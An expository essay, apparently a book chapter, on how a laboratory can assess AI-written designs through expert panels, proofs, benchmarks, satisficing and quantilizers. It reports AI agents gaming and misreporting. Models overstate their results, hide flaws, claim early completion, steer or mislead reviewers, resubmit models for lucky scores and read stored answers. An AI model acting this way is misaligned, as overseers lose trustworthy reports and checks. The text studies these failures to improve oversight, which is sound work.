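Judging a specification for an AI research assistant is more like assessing a research plan than finding bugs in code. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models assess research plans. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

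Before any discussion, two researchers who had scored the same pair of proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then looked at how agreement changed with discussion and with the researchers' confidence. In each case, they compared a researcher's preference with those of two researchers outside the discussion.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
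|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone improved agreement only among the judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, which were fewer than one in five. A panel that follows this example should probably ignore its verdict on most pairs of good specifications, since two halves of the panel might well have ranked them differently.

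The researchers' conversations showed why they disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Conversation can fix both problems. Even careful reading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

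The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart. For each question, the researchers had Opus 4.6 write 80 proposals and then filtered them in several rounds, partly by best-of-N with the same model as grader, until three were left. The human judges saw only proposals that a model had rated highly. The laboratory's panel would be in a similar position if a critic model had screened the oracle's drafts first.

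For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. Models did much worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, which is only narrowly better than chance because each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

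Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

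Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but these pairs are the most like the laboratory's task, because all of the oracle's specifications answer the same request. A critic that prefers whatever addresses the request most directly would favour a draft that repeats the laboratory's concerns in reassuring language. Swapping two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

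General ability didn't guarantee good judgment. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do far better when experimental results can show whether their ideas work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert on each task, using experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37 times, but the contrast with TASTE is plain. In *TasteVal*, a model proposes an experiment, sees the outcome and tries again, whereas a reviewer of proposals has only the text.

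The two tests also score models differently, TasteVal by how far their experiments get and TASTE by whether they agree with researchers. Nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better research. A model that scored 100% on TASTE would match the researchers' approval exactly, including any mistakes they share. It would save the panel time, but as a critic it would add nothing to the panel's own judgment.

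When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past preferences, some models improved, but their explanations suggested that they had often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A critic trained on the panel's past verdicts could likewise learn the members' habits and apply them to thousands of drafts.

### Write-ups that convince the reviewer

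Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes its author's experience of running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, hard projects with little supervision and using AI reviewers to check the work. The models often overstated what they had done, left out problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished.

Having a separate copy of the model review the worker's output helped on straightforward tasks. On difficult tasks, the worker's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the worker had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. When the worker started the review itself, it sometimes gave the reviewer instructions that led to a milder review.

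The author also found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. The shortcut problem can therefore occur even with a critic in place. A laboratory that kept the highest-rated run each time would have been selecting for cheating.

In one case, the author had a model merge the approaches of several parallel runs on the same problem and describe how they differed. One approach openly cheated, which made its results look much better. The model didn't mention this clearly, and the author wasted time improving the merged version. When asked, the model said at once that there had been cheating. Similarly, a model showed the author a dataset without comment, but immediately identified a serious fault in it when asked whether it had any issues.

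These models could apparently notice the problems, but whether they did depended largely on who asked and how. A laboratory could use this with little effort by having its own staff write the reviewers' instructions, withholding the oracle's explanation of its design until the critic has examined the design, and asking direct questions about each known type of flaw. The author tells reviewers not to trust existing write-ups, but finds that reviewers sometimes believe them anyway.

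Redwood Research's account fits a disinterested oracle fairly well, because the author doesn't think the models were carrying out a plan and attributes the behaviour mainly to training that rewarded apparent success on tasks that are hard to check. The account draws on one person's experience, mostly with two models, on work chosen to be difficult. The author says that ordinary programming with close supervision would show much less of this behaviour.

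The Redwood author gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. Cawley's December report of much less cheating on complex tasks suggests that this is happening. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged in late November that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. The Redwood author also thought that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the result. On such tasks, AIs become better at persuading critics as the critics themselves become more capable, and the reviewers in the post did better mainly when somebody told them which kind of cheating to look for.

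## Breaking a design into parts that can be checked

A critic's findings still have to persuade somebody. The laboratory can rely less on persuasion by asking the oracle for separate components, each with an interface, instead of one long specification that the panel accepts or rejects as a whole. An interface states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A component is checkable if a proof, a test or a measurement can settle whether it meets that guarantee. The panel then has to judge only what can't be settled in one of these ways.

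Selecting designs by a check like this is much safer than selecting them by approval. When Reddy M and Karmakar chose among programs by running them, the choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those made by a crude learned judge eventually got worse. A laboratory with a reliable check could ask for 1,024 drafts of a component and use any that passed.

### Sorting the parts of the research assistant

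| Part of the specification | How the laboratory can settle it | What the panel still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for condensing experiment logs | Prove that every run in the original log appears in the condensed one | Whether the entry for each run keeps what a reader needs |
| Limits on tools and computing budget | Prove that the controlling code refuses every request beyond the limits | Whether the limits are sensible |
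| Accuracy of reports | Run a prototype on experiments with known results and count its errors | Whether those experiments resemble later ones |
| Training data | Measure how much is duplicated or comes from retracted papers | Whether the data teach good research habits |
| Training objective | Train a prototype and measure what it does | Whether the objective rewards the right things |

A proof of the first property, that no run goes missing, would cover logs of every length. It would therefore exclude the rule that drops failed runs from very long logs, even if nobody on the panel suspected that length mattered. A guarantee like this can expose flaws that nobody has imagined, whereas a critic working from a list of known flaws finds only those on the list.

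Tests give weaker assurance. If the assistant makes no errors in n test experiments, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. At that confidence level, the laboratory needs about 300 error-free tests to conclude that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to conclude that it is below one in 10,000. These figures hold only if the test experiments are a fair sample of the assistant's later work. Nobody can tell from a specification how a trained model will behave in every situation, so people will always have to test and judge the assistant's conduct.

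Replacing even some of the panel's judgments with checks can slow the spread of shortcuts. In the earlier example, three judged requirements raised the share of designs that leave failed runs out of reports from 20% to 74%. If the laboratory replaces two of the three with checks that designs are equally likely to pass with or without the shortcut, the share rises only to 36%. If one of the checks compares the number of runs in a report with the number in the log, the share falls to zero, but somebody has to think of requiring that comparison.

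### Where the bugs were in verified software

Software engineers have tried this approach on distributed systems, which run on several computers and must keep giving correct answers when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. In formal verification, developers write a precise specification of what the program must do and use a proof-checking program to confirm that the code meets it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16.

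| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols, by which the computers coordinate | 0 | |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the users | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | A test in a sample program repeated a condition the program had just confirmed, so it could never fail |
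| The verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program was correct |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from mismatched assumptions. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used connections that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could make a server overwrite a newer value with an older one. One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from the verified part itself. The proof covered the results of the function that listed a server's missing requests, but not the memory the function needed. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the system.

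The research assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its log component provably keeps every run it receives, but the component that launches experiments reports a run only after the run has produced its first result. Runs that crash at the start would never reach the log, even though both components' guarantees hold.

Dividing a design more finely makes each part easier to check but creates more places for mismatches between parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs. If each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed mismatch, there is a 17% chance of at least one. With 40 parts and 780 pairs, the chance is 54%. A good interface reduces the number of pairs that can affect each other.

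The study nonetheless supports the use of proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, whereas 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled from a year of reports on four unverified systems were in the protocols. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users and the verified ones were research prototypes.

The bugs were also concentrated in the specification, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. A panel with limited time should probably read the equivalent parts of an oracle's design first, and it should test them as well. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates system errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it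 after finding the bugs, so this doesn't show how many new ones it would catch.

### An error in 722 mathematics manuscripts

Proof checking should work best in mathematics, where a recent release makes it possible to compare work with and without checked proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. Only some of the results had formal proofs, which a computer can check. Mathematicians often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. De Moura (2026), its chief architect, emphasises in *Lean* that users need to trust only a small core program, the kernel, and can export a proof to check it independently.

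A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised the error had spread to dependent papers and that he suspected more errors would be found.

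The three withdrawn papers almost certainly lacked complete checked proofs, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step unless the formal version differed from the written one. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Alex Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. A paper that depends on an earlier result can pass a checker if its formal version assumes that result, but its proof is of little use once the earlier result fails.

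The release was also highly selective. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published work on roughly one in eleven. If a person or a model chose the unchecked papers by how convincing they were, some would be there because their mistakes were convincing. The number of attempts doesn't matter for the checked papers, because a valid proof is just as good however many attempts it took.

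### Whether the statement means what people intended

A checked proof establishes only the formal statement as written. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about an OpenAI release in August, points out that a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it addresses the question that matters.

Checking a result sometimes takes very little reading. Anthropic had its Claude models write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. In eleven days the models wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. To trust the final theorem, readers need to read only its one-line statement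 and the definitions it uses. They can skip the intermediate theorems because Lean's kernel checked that the final proof follows from them.

Even the statement of a famous problem can contain a mistake. In January 2026, someone drew attention by claiming to work from a published Lean version of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), the Lean user Tomas Skrivan remembered that version as mostly AI-generated, asked whether experts had checked it, and said he thought it was wrong.

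A research assistant's specification might contain hundreds of guarantees, and it is easy to leave one out. IronFleet's program made sure that a request sent twice took effect only once, but its specification did not mention this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But if a laboratory asked an oracle for many verified versions of such a program and chose the fastest, it might well lose the safeguard, because versions without it would do less work and still pass.

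An oracle that writes both a component and its guarantee may make the same mistake in both. Fonseca and colleagues observe that a verified component can fail only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or tools contain another that lets it through. Suppose 10% of components have a flaw and 10% of guarantees have a gap that would miss it. If these mistakes are unrelated, flaws get through in 1% of components. If a single misunderstanding produces both, flaws get through in as many as 10%.

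Weak guarantees are also easier to prove. If the oracle proves 10% of its strong guarantees and 90% of its weak ones, the panel must catch 89% of the weak ones to keep them from becoming more common. The laboratory can avoid this by writing the guarantees before it asks for any drafts. It can also test a guarantee by breaking the component and seeing whether the proof still passes. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. For three IronFleet functions, it took averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that removed the safeguard but still passed.

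Finally, the checker itself may be faulty. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct, as *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains. Lean had two ways to evaluate a text-handling function, and they gave different answers for one extreme input. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the researchers could prove whatever they liked. The fault was not in Lean's kernel. The proof used a feature that also relies on Lean's compiler, and Lean lists this as an extra assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on. The developers fixed the fault within five days. A laboratory should therefore inspect the assumptions of every proof it accepts, especially if it keeps whatever passes from a very large number of drafts.

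### Letting benchmarks decide instead of people

Many of the laboratory's requirements have no formal statement, but the laboratory can measure some of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied how well AI agents do alignment research when benchmarks rather than human judges decide what counts as success. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce it in a small open model. Each method could use one processor for about 30 minutes.

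Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 40%, while one that closed 90%, 30% and 0% would score zero, despite having the same ordinary average. This rewards methods that improve the behaviour in general. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

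The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers also hid one further benchmark for each failure from them. For every failure, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another neutral test of the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using separate tests to optimise, choose and report is a good defence against the optimizer's curse, and a laboratory could do the same with prototypes.

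The improvements were only partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

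In one experiment, an AI helped to train a slightly more capable model, much as an oracle might help to design its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. To reduce ten failures in that model, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65% on an audit of those failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce.

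### What a benchmark omits

A benchmark has to exist before anyone can optimise against it. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes them slow and expensive to measure. The researchers suggest using records of earlier generations to train a model that predicts the next generation's failures, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.

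In the research assistant's case, a laboratory could use all ten sets of benchmarks and still approve a design that drops failed runs from long logs. The laboratory could also damage abilities it didn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they acknowledge that their methods may harm other abilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

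Two methods with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently. When Chen and colleagues required agents to find more novel methods, the winning methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In Petri's audits, the novel method showed much less power seeking but more sycophancy.

A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases the agent submitted the same model again, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. In ten it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots, so the true number could be higher.

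Faulty measurements can make a bad design look better even if no agent is trying to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another model that rated code from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions. IronFleet's build tool had a similar fault that made it count a crash as a success.

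Wahi lets a mechanical check veto any change that a model has approved, but never the reverse. It also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one system, agents that scored 100% had been reading stored answers, and their true success rate was 68%. A laboratory could plant such cases among its own tests with little effort, but they would catch only agents whose cheating also passes the planted cases.

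### Putting sound pieces back together

Even if every component passes its check, somebody has to decide whether the whole specification is good enough to build. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition is weakest at this step. Some smaller questions will still call for judgment. For example, a laboratory deciding whether its next system is scheming might ask how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model is. Experts could disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

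Current methods for supervising AI by dividing up tasks assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing up tasks can help without that assumption, as long as each small question is easier to judge than the original one. They say it is an open question how often this is true of alignment research. In Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals, some disagreements came from misreading a proposal and others from weighing importance and novelty differently. Smaller questions should help with the first kind but probably not the second.

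The other difficulty is combining the answers. In a mathematical proof, if every step is valid, so is the conclusion. Evidence about an AI system is probabilistic, and how to combine it depends on whether the same mistake could affect several pieces of evidence at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, the combined evidence is much weaker than it seems, even if no paper contains an error when judged on its own.

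Suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% estimate that the next system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the risk to about 0.02%. Now suppose they all rely on one theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence if it is. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, roughly 80 times higher. Further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

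The laboratory could correct for this if it knew about the shared assumption. But some connections are hard to see. Agents may share training data, reviewers may share biases, and a whole field may share a method. Results can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. If you toss two coins and note whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but any two also determine the third. New abilities can create connections too. If a system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

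Relying on fewer papers would simplify the calculation, but the laboratory would have to trust the choice of papers, which an agent would probably make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that safety engineering may help, since engineers in that field already use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments, most of which need tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. They suggest two sources of such tasks. One is questions that an expert can judge easily and a novice can't, which let researchers measure how much a method of supervision helps the novice. The other is research finished after a model's training data ends, so the model can't already know the result. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a completed project and compare how well it and people continue the work. They could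 also test whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires combining connected probabilities correctly.

Another proposal is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read carefully. The agent would be scored on how well a second agent, given only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the original research. Reviewers would have fewer connections to work out, but this would not necessarily expose a false assumption shared by all the original papers, because new studies that relied on the same assumption could predict those papers' conclusions very well.

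## Searching less hard and discounting the score

However many parts of a specification the laboratory can prove or test, the panel will still have to judge the rest, and it will make mistakes. The laboratory can limit the harm from those mistakes without changing the panel, either by searching less hard for a high score or by relying less on the score it gets.

### Taking a design that is good enough

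Armstrong's remedy in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* was satisficing, or accepting an option that meets a standard instead of seeking the best one. He imagined people choosing at random among all the worlds they would call "pretty cool" or better. Marketing worlds win a search for the best world because they impress inspectors so much, but merely acceptable worlds greatly outnumber them, so a random choice would probably not land on a marketing world.

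Armstrong also considered picking the best of a small random sample. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly not include a siren world, but they probably wouldn't include a good one either. He guessed that finding a good one would take a sample of at least a trillion. A commenter suggested looking at worlds one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, which Armstrong agreed was better.

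Suppose the panel accepts the first specification that scores at least 2, in the earlier example where quality and error were normally distributed with equal variances. About 8% of drafts pass, so the panel reads 13 on average, and the accepted design is worth 1.3 on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would be worth 2.3, so the laboratory gives up over 40% of that quality in return for some protection against rare flaws. One such flaw was the rule for rerunning failed tests, which appeared in one draft in 10,000. A draft with that rule scored 10 but was worth −3. The first draft to score at least 2 contains the rule only about once in 800 times, and its average value is still 1.3 when that risk is included.

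Armstrong also suggested searching a small set of realistic options. People might list 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future, which gives 2^25, or about 33.5 million, combinations. He thought a set this small was unlikely to contain a marketing world. Because people had picked decisions they thought important, it was also far more likely than a random set of the same size to contain an acceptable world. Laboratory staff could write 25 design choices for the research assistant, such as whether it may start an experiment without permission, and let the panel choose a combination.

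The laboratory is protected mainly because people wrote and understood every option. The small number of options matters less, because picking the best of their 33.5 million combinations applies up to 25 bits of selection, compared with 10 for the best of 1,024 drafts. Armstrong's crucial condition is that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that is itself optimising for the inspection criteria. Using the reporting rules the panel liked best out of thousands of the oracle's drafts would break a similar condition.

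### Objections to Armstrong's remedies

A commenter doubted that a smaller search helps, since it finds fewer acceptable worlds as well as fewer siren worlds, in the same proportion. Armstrong replied that people in his scenario pick the top-ranked world. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^102 worlds will almost certainly find an acceptable one, and has about one chance in 10^18 of finding a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^121 will almost certainly find a siren or marketing world, which will rank first. The commenter's arithmetic is correct for people who take the first world that looks acceptable, because their risk of choosing a siren or marketing world is one in 10^20, however many worlds they are prepared to look at.

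One participant in the discussion also asked why the top-scoring world should be worse than an ordinary acceptable one. If seeming good and being good are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top scorer is on average as good as a random acceptable world, and searching harder wastes effort but does no harm. Another participant answered that real improvements get harder to find as a world approaches the best possible, while an inspector's biases stay about as easy to exploit. Eventually, the easiest way to raise the score may be to sacrifice quality. This is plausible, but it doesn't always happen at the modest levels of search that people have tested. Gui and colleagues, for instance, found no such harm outside programming tasks.

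A random choice is also only as good as the set it draws from. One commenter suspected that Armstrong was implicitly giving more weight to plausible worlds, which are plausible partly because people would act to bring them about. Human values would then account for some of the benefit that he credited to the random choice.

### The satisficer's curse

A laboratory that accepts anything above a standard will still overrate what it accepts. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. This curse can affect a laboratory that reviews a single draft, because it requires neither a set of options, as the optimizer's curse does, nor rival bidders, as the similar winner's curse does. Marks calls it the most general of the three.

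In the example, drafts that score at least 2 have an average score of 2.6 but an average value of 1.3, so the panel overrates them by 1.3 points. If the panel accepts only drafts that score at least 4, the gap grows to 2.2, nearly as large as for the best of 1,000 drafts. A high enough standard amounts to a hard search, because the panel has to read about 430 drafts to find one that scores at least 4.

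### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed satisficing into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper *Quantilizers*, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer takes possible actions from a source that produces some more often than others, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

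Suppose the oracle writes 10,000 specifications, the panel ranks them, and the laboratory builds one of the top ten at random, so q is 0.001. If one draft in a million is dangerous, the batch contains 0.01 dangerous drafts on average. Each draft has at most a one-in-ten chance of being built, so the chance that the laboratory builds a dangerous one is at most 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

In general, picking at random from the top fraction q of designs has an expected harm at most 1/q times that of picking at random from the source. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. It holds however the panel ranks the designs, even if every dangerous one comes first.

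Best-of-N has a similar limit, with N in place of 1/q. Taylor showed that a quantilizer is the best strategy within a given limit of this kind. Its gain over best-of-N is small in the normal example, where a random design from the top 0.1% is worth 2.4 and the best of 1,000 is worth 2.3. The greater advantage is that the laboratory can read more drafts without raising the limit, as long as it keeps q the same.

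The next table adds the rule for rerunning failed tests.

| Share of drafts the laboratory chooses from | Average quality if no draft has the rule | Average quality if one in 10,000 has it | Chance of building a design with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | −3.0 | 100% |

The chance of building a flawed design is as high as the limit allows in every row, because the panel scores the rule above everything else. Demski and Garrabrant warn that raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance until a failure, which may be sudden. They also ask how anyone would estimate the numbers needed to set that level.

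*Another view of quantilizers* extends the reasoning to flaws of any size by treating the score as an estimate that is fairly accurate on average over the source. Suppose the panel overestimates drafts by an average of 0.02 points. A design that appears once in a million drafts could be overrated by 20,000 points without raising that average, so a laboratory that picks the top scorer has no protection. If it picks at random from the top 1%, the average overestimate is at most 0.02/0.01, or 2 points, so designs that score 6 on average would be worth at least 4 on average. If no value of q guarantees a better result than building nothing, the cautious solution is to build nothing.

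Randomness alone does not provide this protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a learning system whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. A system that tries every situation, then settles in a random one with a reward above a set level, does nearly as well as possible if the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of them. The paper finds no comparable guarantee for soft-max, a common alternative that weights options by an exponential function of their score. Training on approval reweights designs in a way similar to soft-max.

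### When the source can't be trusted

If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous and q is 0.001, the limit on the risk is 100%, which is no guarantee. The laboratory therefore has to know how often the oracle writes dangerous designs. It cannot learn this by reviewing the designs, since the panel may approve exactly the dangerous ones.

Training on approval can invalidate the guarantee before the laboratory chooses a design. In the earlier example, such training multiplied the odds of a design that scored seven points above the rest by about 1,100. A flawed design with that advantage that appeared in one draft in a million before training would appear in about one in 900 afterward. The guarantee applies to the source the laboratory samples, so the laboratory should draw its drafts from an oracle that has not been trained on approval.

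Quantilizing also does little about common flaws. It protects best against disasters that almost never appear in the source of the drafts. If 20% of drafts leave failed runs out of every report, and the panel prefers those drafts, then every draft in the top 20% could have that flaw. The rule that drops failed runs from very long logs would be just as hard to exclude if many ordinary designs contained it.

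MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The laboratory might do this with an oracle that imitates specifications written by competent engineers. Its designs would rarely contain sabotage, but they would still contain the ordinary mistakes engineers make. The laboratory would also be choosing among the better designs that people might have written, which may not help much if it turned to an oracle because people couldn't do the job.

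The limit also weakens over repeated choices. If the laboratory picks two components separately, each from the top eighth of its drafts, a particular pair can become 64 times as likely as it was in the source. Choosing from the top eighth of complete pairs allows a factor of only 8. With ten components picked separately, the factor is about a billion. A laboratory that divides a specification into parts should therefore make its final random choice among whole designs, because some dangers may arise only from an unlucky combination. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

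The limit covers the choice of a design but not what the successor does afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build agents that also quantilize. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be rare in the source it samples from. That may not help here, because engineers commonly specify AIs that maximise some score.

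### Discounting the score in practice

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by adjusting the estimates without changing the search. An analyst first states how good such options usually are and how accurate the estimates are. The analyst then combines this information with each estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, and ranks the options by the results.

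With normal distributions, the corrected value of a design with score s is m + k(s − m), where m is the average quality of the oracle's designs and k is, as before, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality. If k is the same for every design, the correction doesn't change which design the laboratory prefers, but the laboratory may decide from the corrected value not to build anything.

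The correction can change which design is chosen if the panel judges some designs more accurately than others. Suppose the average quality is 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for conventional designs and 3 for strange ones. A conventional design that scores 7.5 then has a corrected value of 7.25, while a strange one that scores 9 is corrected to 5.8.

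A commenter on the post gave a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label was exact and read 50. The other nine boxes held 45 coins each, but the commenter had altered each of their labels by the difference between two 20-sided dice rolls. The highest label read 60, so anyone who trusted it would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

The size of the reviewers' errors is hard to measure. Having two panels score the same designs reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, errors common to both panels have a variance of 1, and each panel's private errors have a variance of 0.25. The two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.89. If the laboratory uses this correlation as k, the factor by which it discounts scores, it will expect a design that scores 4 points above average to be 3.6 points better,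 when it should expect 1.8. To measure shared errors, it would have to build or exhaustively audit some past designs, preferably chosen at random, and compare the results with their scores. An audit would still miss any flaws that both it and the reviewers overlook.

Another commenter objected that corrected estimates are still estimates, and that the correction could at worst hide old mistakes. The objection is fair if a laboratory guesses its error rates. A third recommended examining the most promising options hardest, to see whether their apparent advantage is real, and then penalising any remaining uncertainty. The panel can start with implausibly high scores. In the normal example, the best of 10,000 drafts should score about 5.4. If the winner scores 10, the laboratory should suspect that it has found something like the rule that lets the assistant rerun failed tests.

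#### Penalising unfamiliar answers

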